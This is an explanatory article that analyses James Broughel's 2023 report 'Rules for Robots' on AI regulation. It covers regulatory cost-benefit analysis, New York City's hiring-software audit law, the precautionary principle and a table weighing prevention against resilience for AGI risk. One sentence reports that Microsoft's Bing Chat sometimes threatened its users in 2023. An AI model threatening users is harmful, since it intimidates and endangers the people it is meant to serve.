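# James Broughel's "Rules for Robots" framework for governing AI

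## The 2023 report, its author and the regulatory analysis behind it

*Rules for Robots*, subtitled *A Framework for AI Governance*, is a 20-page report by the economist James Broughel on how the United States should decide whether to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that works to remove government barriers to business, published it in autumn 2023. Broughel proposes a test for new AI rules but no rules of his own. Anyone who wants a new rule should first show that a real problem exists and that the rule would fix it at a reasonable cost, much as federal agencies are supposed to do before they regulate. He accepts that some regulation will be necessary where current law is inadequate and markets fail badly.

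The report came out at some point between 13 September and 27 October 2023. The latest source in Broughel's footnotes dates from the first of those days, and on the second, Gingrich 360's *Newt's World Episode 622* (2023), a podcast by the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, presented the work as CEI's new report. The title circulates in two versions because the web edition, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, has the subtitle "A framework for governance of AI".

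### Broughel and the Mercatus Center

Broughel wrote the AI report as a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, though readers often credit it to the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research organisation at George Mason University in Virginia. The mistake is understandable, because he took his doctorate at George Mason and spent years at Mercatus before the institute hired him from there. According to The CGO's *James Broughel*, he rose to senior research fellow at Mercatus and specialised in regulatory procedure and cost-benefit analysis. The America First Policy Institute's *James Broughel* now lists him as a senior research advisor in its Office for Fiscal and Regulatory Analysis. Throughout his career he has studied how governments make rules and what those rules cost.

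The report does owe part of its method to Mercatus. In February 2012 Broughel, then a program associate there, wrote a four-page brief called *Regulatory Alternatives* with Jerry Ellig, an economist who had been at the centre since 1996. Ellig and Broughel (2012) complained that agencies tend to pick a rule first and look at the alternatives afterwards, if at all. They borrowed a story from the economist Gordon Tullock about a Roman emperor who judged a singing contest. The first singer was so bad that the emperor gave the prize to the second without hearing him, though the second might have been worse.

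The brief listed nine kinds of alternatives, taken from government guidance, that agencies should consider, such as requiring disclosure instead of regulating directly, or setting different requirements for firms of different sizes. The 2023 report repeats all nine in the same order and almost the same words. Broughel added one more, registration or certification in place of licensing. This addition is significant because licences for advanced AI were among the most discussed ideas that year.

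Ellig also supplied the evidence on how well agencies analyze their rules. Mercatus ran a Regulatory Report Card, in which trained evaluators scored the analysis behind federal rules on 12 criteria, from 0 for no useful content to 5 for a comprehensive job. In *Comprehensive Regulatory Impact Analysis*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Ellig (2015) gave the results for 108 economically significant rules proposed between 2008 and 2012. The average score was no higher than 3.2 out of 5 on any of the four main elements of an analysis, and he told the senators that all four averages would be Fs as letter grades. The 2012 brief gives figures for the 87 rules scored in the first two years. Agencies identified no alternatives for seven of them, and for nearly 40 percent they gave no information on which option would bring the largest net benefit.

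Ellig found no significant difference between the scores of the Bush and Obama administrations, which counts against the suspicion that a market-oriented centre marks regulators harshly for partisan reasons. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, has also criticised agencies' work, describing several cost-benefit analyses from the first Trump administration as sloppy and even amateurish. A 2014 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies discussed alternatives for 81 percent of major rules and put a dollar figure on costs for 97 percent. These figures do not necessarily contradict the centre's harsher marks because, as Ellig pointed out, GAO checked only whether these elements were present, not how good they were.

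Broughel calls his principles "well agreed-upon", and formally they are, but he concedes, citing Ellig, that regulators follow them inconsistently. The low marks show that many ordinary federal rules have failed to meet the standard he sets for AI proposals.

### Washington in 2023

The report was a response to a series of proposals made within about six months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk was among the signers. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, he asked for a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. Microsoft's president,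 Brad Smith, echoed him a few days later.

Congress was also working on AI policy. In June, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, released his SAFE Innovation Framework, which listed priorities such as security, accountability and explainability. That month, members of both parties also introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a US AI law, in which they proposed an independent oversight body to run a licensing regime.

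Broughel calls this "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, in which governments adopt a solution before they understand the problem or have established that there is one. The phrase comes from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, and Broughel found it in a 1997 essay on global warming by Fred Smith, CEI's founder. He thought the AI proposals had this fault because they were vague about both the harm they were meant to prevent and how they would prevent it. He feared that hasty rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. He also acknowledged that critics of regulation can lack detail too.

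Broughel's complaint was fair to much of what he read, but "rulemaking" is an odd word for it, since open letters and a senator's list of priorities are not rules. Such documents usually contain little evidence because they come at the start of a policy argument. He could point to few laws already in force in the United States, the main one being a New York City ordinance on hiring software. His complaint is stronger as a warning about what Congress might do next, and he uses it that way, urging legislators to take longer and get the law right the first time.

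### Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4

Broughel thinks the United States already has the procedure it needs to evaluate AI regulations before adopting them. Congress passes statutes but leaves much of the detail to agencies, which write regulations with the force of law. Since the early 1980s, presidents of both parties have ordered those agencies to study the likely effects of important regulations before issuing them.

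Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993, is the order now in force. It directs agencies to identify and assess alternatives to direct regulation, and to prepare a full analysis of costs and benefits for the largest rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit in the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews draft rules and can send them back. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) gives the usual threshold for a full analysis as an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, though a rule can also qualify if it materially harms, for example, jobs or public health.

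Circular A-4 is OMB's manual for the analysis. Under the 2003 version, an agency should explain which market failure justifies the rule, compare a broad range of alternatives (including some it has no legal power to adopt) and add up the benefits and costs to people in the United States. Effects abroad are reported separately. Benefits count for less the later they arrive, and the discount rate is the percentage reduction for each year of delay. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, gives the 2003 default as 7 percent, with lower rates allowed in some cases.

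Broughel specifies that he relies on the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which matters because OMB was rewriting it while he worked. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), in *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, traces the rewrite to a 2023 executive order by President Biden. OMB published a draft in April of that year, and Cordes, an economist at George Washington University, was one of eight peer reviewers. In November, a few weeks after Broughel's report appeared, OMB (2023) issued the final text, which replaced the 2003 version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists the main changes: a default discount rate of 2 percent, a recommendation to consider effects worldwide, and weights that let agencies count a dollar for a poor household as more than a dollar for a rich one. Cordes thought an update was overdue but objected to the weights because he thought they mixed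 a judgement about fairness into a measure of efficiency.

The new version lasted about fourteen months. On 31 January 2025, *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text. President Trump also revoked Biden's order but kept Executive Order 12866, so agencies must again follow the two documents on which Broughel built his framework. People still argue over which rules the requirement should cover. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, drew attention to an article from that November in which two analysts at the Tax Law Center asked for tax and benefit rules to be exempt.

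The choice between the two versions matters a good deal for AI, because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns harms that are worldwide and far in the future. The 2003 circular discounts future harms more heavily and has agencies report foreign ones separately. Preventing $1 million of harm thirty years from now is worth about $131,000 today at a discount rate of 7 percent a year, and about $552,000 at 2 percent. For harm a century away, the figures are roughly $1,150 and $138,000, a 120-fold difference. Broughel names no discount rate, and his framework does not depend on one. Still, an agency that strictly followed the 2003 text would find a long-range AI rule much harder to justify than under the text of November 2023.

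The 2025 order also added requirements that are much blunter than anything in *Rules for Robots*. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten old ones to repeal, and for fiscal year 2025 the total added cost of all new regulations had to be well below zero. Both requirements limit the number and cost of rules without counting their benefits. A rule that cost $10 million and saved $1 billion would easily pass a cost-benefit test but would still need ten repeals, unless it fell under an exemption such as the one for national security.

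The executive orders on regulatory analysis do not bind Congress. They are the president's instructions to the executive branch, and an administration in a hurry can overlook them. Ellig found that administrations of both parties accepted less thorough analysis for their political priorities, and he asked Congress to require this analysis by statute and let courts enforce the requirement. When he testified, the orders did not cover independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

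Broughel wants the same principles to govern legislation and the proposals of international bodies. This is the new part of his framework, and no law requires it. Most of what he criticised in 2023 came from senators, companies and campaigners, none of whom had to write a regulatory analysis. They have to be persuaded to write one, and the argument for doing so rests on basic economics.

### Market failure, government failure and opportunity cost

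According to Broughel, a proposal must usually start by showing a market failure, meaning that people have a need someone could meet at an acceptable price, but the market leaves it unmet, typically because information is missing or people cannot coordinate. For example, an employer buying software to screen job applicants may be unable to tell which product treats applicants fairly. Vendors then cannot charge extra for fairness, so fewer invest in it. A disclosure rule might help by giving employers that information.

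Economists normally also count harms to outsiders, called externalities, as market failures, and Cordes lists them among the traditional forms. Broughel's definition leaves them implicit, which is awkward when the subject is AI, because many of the people AI might hurt are not customers, such as someone who loses her savings to a caller using a cloned voice.

Government failure is the same kind of inefficiency, but caused by public policy. If a state requires hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money, there will be fewer braiders and higher prices, whether or not quality improves. Broughel expects AI licences to have a similar effect, shutting out small firms and open-source developers, who publish their systems for others to use and modify. The concept of government failure is standard at his former employer, the Mercatus Center. Its *Ten Principles for Better Regulation* counts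 it as good practice for an agency to say whether markets or government have failed.

Opportunity cost is the value of what one gives up by choosing one option over another. If a clinic spends $50,000 on an audit of its scheduling software, it cannot spend that money on a nurse, so the opportunity cost of the audit is the value of the work the nurse would have done. With AI, Broughel is most concerned about losing innovation, including products that might have saved lives. His case against precaution as a general policy starts with this concern.

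### The risks on the list

Before applying any of these ideas, Broughel sets out what people fear from AI under twelve headings. Several concern information: data security, privacy, disinformation, biased decisions and the use of copyrighted work. Others concern particular settings, where AI might misdiagnose a patient, help a student cheat or crash a car. He also lists weapons, surveillance and other abuses by governments, and the loss of jobs. Existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, comes last. Broughel calls it hypothetical but worth considering, and accepts that it may need more aggressive remedies than the rest. He also mentions the danger that regulators will fail to keep up with the technology.

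His main conclusion from the list is that no single law could suit everything on it, since sensible rules for a driverless car would make no sense for a military drone. Many of the risks also arise in fields that the government already regulates. He borrows a distinction from Adam Thierer, a writer on technology policy, who calls technologies "born captive" if they enter a field that already has rules, as driverless cars do, and "born free" if they enter a field that has none, as a chatbot for writing poems would.

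Broughel uses the distinction to argue for restraint in both cases. When a technology is born captive, he wants officials to ask whether the old rules still make sense and to consider removing some. When it is born free, he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the first rule. The distinction works well enough for a car or a medical scanner, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which may write a poem for one user and interpret a blood test for the next, and so belongs to both an unregulated field and a regulated one.

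## The four-step test for proposed AI rules

Broughel wants anyone who proposes an AI rule to do four things in order: show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list alternative ways to reach it, and rank them. Little in the sequence is specific to AI, and an analyst who works with Circular A-4 would recognise all of it. He mostly contributes examples of how AI proposals tend to go wrong at each step.

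### Demonstrating a problem and finding its cause

The first step is the most demanding. The proposer has to identify a market or government failure, give evidence that it is real, and show that it is severe or systemic. They also need a theory of what causes it, supported by evidence. Broughel imagines a regulator who claims that AI-generated misinformation harmed an election. Broughel would not accept a few isolated examples as sufficient evidence, especially for a federal rule.

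Broughel cares about causes because a rule that treats only a symptom leaves the problem in place. Suppose a facial recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often than others. A regulator could order auditors to check the results by hand and correct the mistakes, but the system would keep making them. If the developers trained it on too few faces of that race, the lasting remedy is better training data.

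Diagnosis is usually harder than the example suggests, and Broughel says only that the data may be the cause. Treating the symptom can also be worthwhile. Someone the police have wrongly matched to a suspect needs that error corrected now, whatever happens to the training data later.

### Defining the outcome

The second step should produce a measurable goal and a plan for tracking progress. Broughel wants goals that describe the results of using AI in a particular setting, such as a specific reduction in misidentifications, rather than a broad aim like "fair AI" or the adoption of a favoured technology. Regulators should decide in advance which data they will collect, how and how often, and set milestones so that they can change course. He expects some early failure and does not consider it proof that a rule is bad.

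Some of the indicators Broughel suggests are weak. The number of misinformation reports could rise simply because people have learned where to send them. In a survey of perceived fairness, applicants may rate a process as fair because they cannot see how it works.

### Listing the alternatives

Broughel's list of alternatives starts with doing nothing, which is also the baseline for measuring the costs and benefits of the other options. It continues with removing existing regulations, relying on private governance (such as an industry code of ethics), and using soft law, meaning government guidelines and voluntary agreements. Existing privacy, discrimination and consumer protection laws may also cover the problem.

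Broughel considers new rules only after that, starting with those that leave firms the most freedom. These include disclosure requirements and rules that work through prices, such as tradable permits for computing power or tax breaks for responsible practices. Regulators can also vary a rule's strictness or start date.

Broughel lists nine options for driverless cars. The government could do nothing, or it could encourage the industry to form a body that sets and enforces its own standards, follow voluntary testing guidelines, or build a database of incidents. It could also require testing before deployment, enforce maintenance and upgrade schedules, set minimum performance standards, write liability laws for accidents, or create a federal incident database. Broughel would want a theory and evidence for each. An agency that compared only different kinds of mandatory testing would have too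 narrow a list. Oddly, none of the nine options removes an existing rule, although his checklist includes deregulation and cars are heavily regulated.

Broughel generally prefers performance standards to design standards. A design standard might require every driverless car to carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A performance standard would require the car to recognise pedestrians and traffic signs with a certain accuracy, and let the manufacturer decide how. Firms can then look for cheaper methods, and the rule does not favour companies that sell lidar. But someone must be able to measure the performance, which is feasible for a car's ability to spot a cyclist but much harder for the safety of a general-purpose chatbot, because people may ask it about anything.

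### Ranking the alternatives

Broughel recommends three methods for the last step. Cost-benefit analysis converts all of a rule's effects into money and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares rules by their cost per unit of an agreed result, such as one fraud prevented. Risk-risk analysis compares the risks a rule reduces with the risks it creates.

The methods can give different results. Suppose a regulator must choose between two safety rules for driverless vans, with the invented costs and effects below. The calculation values each prevented death at $10 million and assumes that every $100 million of cost leads to one additional death elsewhere. Both figures are close to published estimates.

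| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost (invented) | $10 million | $240 million |
| Deaths prevented a year (invented) | 5 | 40 |
| Cost-benefit: net benefit | $40 million | **$160 million** |
| Cost-effectiveness: cost per death prevented | **$2 million** | $6 million |
| Risk-risk: deaths prevented minus deaths caused | 4.9 | **37.6** |

Rule A is more cost-effective because it prevents each death at a third of the cost, but Rule B does better on cost-benefit and risk-risk analysis because it prevents many more deaths. If Rule B cost twice as much, its net benefit would fall to minus $80 million, and Rule A would do better on cost-benefit analysis. Rule B would still do better on risk-risk analysis, saving about 35 lives on net compared with 5 for Rule A.

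Broughel notes that the methods often converge, and he suggests combining them. He also says when some of them fit best. Cost-effectiveness analysis, for example, suits cases where people already agree on the goal. But he gives no general rule for resolving conflicts between the methods, which leaves regulators some room to pick the one that gives the answer they wanted.

### How spending can cost lives

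It may seem strange that a safety rule could kill anyone. The reasoning is that people ultimately pay for regulation through higher prices or lower wages, and poorer people spend less on their health. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimated that one additional death results from every $75.4 million to $123.2 million of regulatory cost, in 2015 dollars. W. Kip Viscusi is an economist at Vanderbilt University, and the formula comes from his earlier paper, *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994):

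cost per additional death = value of a statistical life ÷ marginal propensity to spend on health

The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay, or accept, for a small change in their risk of death. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $940 a year to accept an additional one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the total is $9.4 million for one expected death. Broughel and Viscusi took the $9.4 million figure from the US Department of Transportation.

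The marginal propensity to spend on health is the part of each additional dollar of income that goes to healthcare. The estimate uses a healthcare share of between 10.9 and 17.8 percent of income, depending on whether one looks at households or the whole economy. Multiplying by 0.7, because health spending rises more slowly than income, gives 7.6 and 12.5 cents per dollar. Dividing $9.4 million by each gives the two ends of the range. A loss of $100 million therefore leads people to cut health spending by roughly $10 million, which is about what they would pay to prevent one death. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) later raised the range to between $83.1 million and $133.8 million, in 2019 dollars.

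At the lower end of the 2017 range, a regulation costing $754 million would lead to ten deaths. Broughel and Viscusi derive these deaths from a model in which health spending increases safety at a predictable rate; nobody has observed them. Earlier researchers compared incomes with death rates and got much lower thresholds for the United States, from $8 million to $26 million per death. Broughel and Viscusi reasonably distrust those figures, because illness is a cause of lower income as well as a result of it. The studies of windfalls that they review have mixed results. One found that Swedish lottery winners became less likely to die, and another found no effect of wealth on adult mortality.

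Even if the estimate is right, few rules are expensive enough to fail the test. The same paper looked at nine federal air pollution rules, whose average estimated costs ran from $200,000 to $24 million per life saved. These were all well below the threshold, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a net increase in deaths. Viscusi (2020), in *Efficient Risk Regulations Do Not Increase Risks*, argued that a rule which passes a cost-benefit test makes people safer on balance. He disagreed with Broughel, who had advocated valuing lives by the financial cost of death, which Viscusi thought undervalued them by an order of magnitude.

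The mortality estimate is least useful for rules that are not meant to save lives, such as the many AI proposals about privacy, bias or copyright. A privacy rule prevents few deaths, if any, so an analyst who counted only deaths would reject it even if it cost very little.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Broughel warns that the costs of New York City's ordinance on hiring software, Local Law 144, "could well end up being substantial", but he did not apply his four steps to it. The application here is this report's own and relies mostly on evidence from after 2023.

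The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *AEDT FAQ*). An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate of 0.4 divided by the men's rate of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

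The law gets perhaps halfway through step 1. Research had shown that hiring software can discriminate, and Broughel counts discrimination among the better-supported concerns about AI. But nobody knew how widespread the problem was, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found no reliable figure for how many employers use such tools. By Broughel's standard, the law also treats a symptom rather than the cause, because it regulates the employers, most of whom lease the software, and not the vendors who build and train it. The city took this approach because many vendors are outside its jurisdiction.

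The law does worst at step 2. The city set no minimum impact ratio and no target for reducing discrimination, and it keeps no central collection of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Many audits lacked demographic data. If another 30 women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, the true impact ratio would be about 0.62. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

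The law looks better on step 3, because disclosure is among the least intrusive kinds of new rule on Broughel's list. The city could have compared disclosure with enforcing existing discrimination law, or with a performance standard such as a minimum impact ratio. A public register of audits would have been a modest addition and made the disclosures far easier to use.

Step 4 requires figures for costs and benefits, which are hard to get, as the evidence on compliance shows. Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only certain tools, such as those whose score counts for more than any other factor in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools are covered, and outsiders cannot check, a situation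 the researchers call "null compliance".

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Enforcement may now become stricter. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will take a more aggressive approach in general.

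Broughel's warning about cost is therefore still unproven. Few employers appear to have paid for audits, though Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some avoided the tools because of the law. That is a loss if the software was better than the recruiters, and a benefit if it was worse. His complaint about regulating before understanding the problem is better supported. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, more than four years after the city passed a law to regulate them.

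### When companies hold the evidence

The audits are poor, but without the law many employers would have had little reason to publish them. The main objection to tests like Broughel's is similar. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks and makes the missing evidence harder to gather.

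One reason is that companies choose what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal motive not to write down dangers, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Other harms are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

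Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering the most advanced systems, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

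They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. This is a good reason to check who is asking for evidence, but it does not show that Broughel is wrong to ask for it.

Broughel could accept much of their programme. He prefers disclosure to direct controls and registration to licensing, and he calls for urgent academic research because policymakers have so little information. But he could fairly reply that a rule meant to generate information needs a clear goal and a way to track it, like any other rule. New York's Local Law 144 is largely a process rule, and it produced little usable evidence because the city left employers so much discretion.

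His answer is weaker where companies hold the data, because academics cannot study what firms keep private. A disclosure rule would still have to pass step 1, which might require the evidence the rule was meant to uncover. Broughel also worries about disclosure rules that involve intrusive audits or expose trade secrets. A sensible amendment would be to count new information as a benefit in step 4 and to ask for less proof when a rule costs little and is easy to reverse, so that a registration form would need less evidence than a ban. He does not propose this, but his framework could accommodate it.

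### Whether inaction must pass the test

In principle, the test also covers inaction and deregulation. Doing nothing is one of the alternatives an analyst must rank, and Broughel asks for a theory and evidence to support every option. A claim of government failure needs proof just as a claim of market failure does.

In practice, Broughel is more lenient with the options he likes. He suggests that reducing regulation "might spur innovation" and calls companies' voluntary principles laudable, but gives no evidence that either would work. He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants regulation before harm has appeared. His short summary of the report, *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates* (Competitive Enterprise Institute), makes market-based approaches the default unless there is convincing evidence against them.

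A default can be reasonable, since someone has to bear the burden of proof, and Broughel thinks a presumption of liberty served the internet well. But a default matters most when evidence is scarce, and he says evidence about AI is scarce. In many cases, the presumption would therefore settle the question before anyone had ranked the alternatives.

If Broughel applied step 1 equally to both sides, supporters of repealing Local Law 144 would have to show that the law does serious harm. Reports of a few employers giving up their software are the kind of anecdote he rejects, so the repeal would fail at step 1, as the law itself arguably should have. If the burden of proof instead always fell on those who want regulation, the city would have to justify keeping the law, and it never arranged to collect the data it would need.

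## Precaution, existential risk and the choice between prevention and resilience

The precautionary principle holds that a possible serious harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. Broughel sums it up as "better to be safe than sorry" and rejects it as a general rule because restrictions have opportunity costs, which may include lives that the technology would have saved. No option is therefore safe, so a rule of choosing the safe option gives regulators no guidance.

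Broughel cites two earlier critics of the precautionary principle, whose arguments differ slightly. Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, made a logical objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He pointed out that a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and that slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but also denies them good ones. A regulator who had to avoid every possible risk could neither ban these things nor allow them. Sunstein concluded that the principle leads "in no direction at all". It seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest.

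Gregory Conko, who directed food safety policy at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, had made a more practical complaint in the institute's *Throwing Precaution to the Wind* (2000). He found nothing inherently dangerous in the principle's wording but objected to how European governments used it. That February, four German ministers had cited it when they called for a moratorium on a genetically engineered corn, a day before its expected approval and against the advice of the government's own scientific commission. Conko thought the principle leads to stagnation and that the same attitude could have held back polio vaccines and antibiotics.

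Sunstein criticized only strong versions of the precautionary principle, which demand regulation even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He accepted weak versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Broughel does not distinguish between the two, so his dismissal of the principle is too broad. A cheap testing requirement adopted while the evidence is still incomplete would fit the weak version, so Sunstein's criticism would not apply to it.

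Sunstein's argument that no option is safe also applies to leaving AI alone. It removes a presumption in favour of restriction, but Broughel needs a separate argument for a presumption in favour of markets.

### The golden rice example

Broughel's example of precaution going wrong is golden rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. Broughel blames European regulation of genetically modified crops for delaying the rice, by as much as ten years on some estimates, and for the loss of "countless lives". His source is a 2019 book by the science writer Ed Regis.

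A ten-year delay is plausible but hard to verify. Researchers announced golden rice in 2000, and the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing in 2021. Regulation explains only part of those 21 years. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much better one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it with local varieties, and early lines yielded poorly in field trials. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, argued in 2016 that such problems had delayed the rice more than its opponents had. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blamed regulation.

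The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had cost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life over roughly a decade. Their estimate depends on when the rice would otherwise have been ready and how many people would have eaten it. The link to Europe is indirect, since the countries that needed the rice were mostly in Asia and made their own decisions.

Broughel would have a better example today. In April 2024, a Philippine appeals court halted commercial growing of golden rice because it saw no scientific consensus on the crop's safety. Breeders had already finished their work and the country's regulators had approved the rice, so the court's caution was clearly what stopped it.

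### When Broughel accepts precaution

Broughel makes an exception for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. If AI software would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens, he thinks the law could reasonably restrict access to it. He says the argument for strict controls is strongest in cases like this.

The difficulty with requiring a harm to be "fairly likely" is that this can exclude risks with greater expected harm. The philosopher Huw Price thinks public debate about AI has neglected a simple safety rule, which he states in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023): the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, a 50 percent chance of 1,000 deaths means 500 expected deaths. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths means 10,000, twenty times as many, even though it is not fairly likely.

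Sunstein is closer to Price than to Broughel. Even in 2003 he wrote that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. He later proposed two principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). The first is that regulators should pay to keep open the option of preventing a harm later if it is irreversible and they know little about it. The second is that they should take extra precautions against the worst outcome if it is catastrophic. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, from the same year, he also argued for precaution on political grounds, because officials tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later.

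In some cases Sunstein would even use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities would sensibly choose B. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has called AI a prime example of a technology that suits this approach.

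But Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, limits the maximin rule in ways that help Broughel's case. He calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general, and attractive only in certain cases. One is a catastrophe so bad that preventing it is worth the cost even if it is highly improbable. Broughel's wording would exclude this case. Another is true uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities.

Even then, the rule works best when people care little about what they give up, and with AI they might give up a great deal. In *'We simply do not know'*, an essay on such uncertainty, Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Together, his writings support a lower threshold than Broughel's for taking a catastrophe seriously, but they do not support a rule that every precaution is justified.

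### A procedure borrowed from the Kyoto debate

For existential risk, Broughel adds a second procedure to his four steps. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of activities. He adapted it from the 1997 essay by Fred Smith that is also his source for "Ready! Fire! Aim!". Smith was arguing against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

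Under this procedure, policymakers answer three questions in order. The scientific question is whether AGI is feasible and, if so, when. The economic question is whether its risks would be existential, moderate or benign. The political question is whether a solution is infeasible, feasible at high cost, feasible at low cost, or unnecessary. Policymakers should choose between two kinds of insurance, prevention and resilience, only after answering all three. Prevention means stopping the risk from the top down with rules, licences or bans, while resilience means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens.

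Smith used hurricanes to explain resilience in *Global Warming Conference*, his remarks at a 1997 CEI event. He noted that similar storms hit Florida and Bangladesh but kill far more people in Bangladesh. Americans get early warnings, own cars and can afford to leave for a while. He thought it better to make poor countries rich enough to survive storms than to try to prevent them.

Broughel combines the answers into eight scenarios:

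| Is AGI feasible? | How grave is the risk? | Can policy achieve the desired outcome? | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at high cost | Either |
| Yes | Existential | Yes, at low cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at high cost | Either |
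| Yes | Moderate | Yes, at low cost | Either |
| Yes | Benign | Already available for free | Resilience |

Resilience is better than prevention in four of the eight scenarios, and the other four are undecided. Broughel infers that resilience should be the default, though he adds that the best choice depends on the context.

### Why counting scenarios does not settle the default

The inference fails because the eight scenarios are not equally likely or equally important. Someone who gives a 90 percent probability to the two scenarios where the risk is existential and a solution exists would learn nothing from knowing that resilience is the better choice in four others.

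The count also depends on how one draws the table. If Broughel had divided costs into low, medium and high, there would be ten scenarios, and resilience would be the better choice in only four. It is the better choice in those four almost by definition, because in two of them AGI poses no danger and in the other two prevention cannot work.

The fourth row is the strangest because Broughel leaves it undecided, although prevention should surely win if policy can avert an existential catastrophe at low cost. His reason is that prevention might create new dangers, but those dangers are part of its cost. If the total is still low once they are counted, there is little case left for resilience. The hurricane example does not help here either, because nobody can rebuild after extinction as Florida can after a storm. Wealth would have to fund defences in advance, and some of those would closely resemble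 prevention.

Smith's own method was better than Broughel's table. He used much the same material in his *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment, House Committee on Science*, shortly before the Kyoto meeting in December 1997. He said that prevention was not the obvious best strategy in any of his four outcomes, but he also wanted analysts to estimate the probability of each possible mistake, multiply it by the damage, and compare the expected damage. Broughel also says that one must weigh the relative risks of the two strategies, but his table leaves that step out.

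Smith's testimony also shows that a careful procedure can give a bad answer if the person using it starts by misjudging the probabilities. He thought it "highly likely" that people were not significantly affecting the climate, but in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on warming unequivocal.

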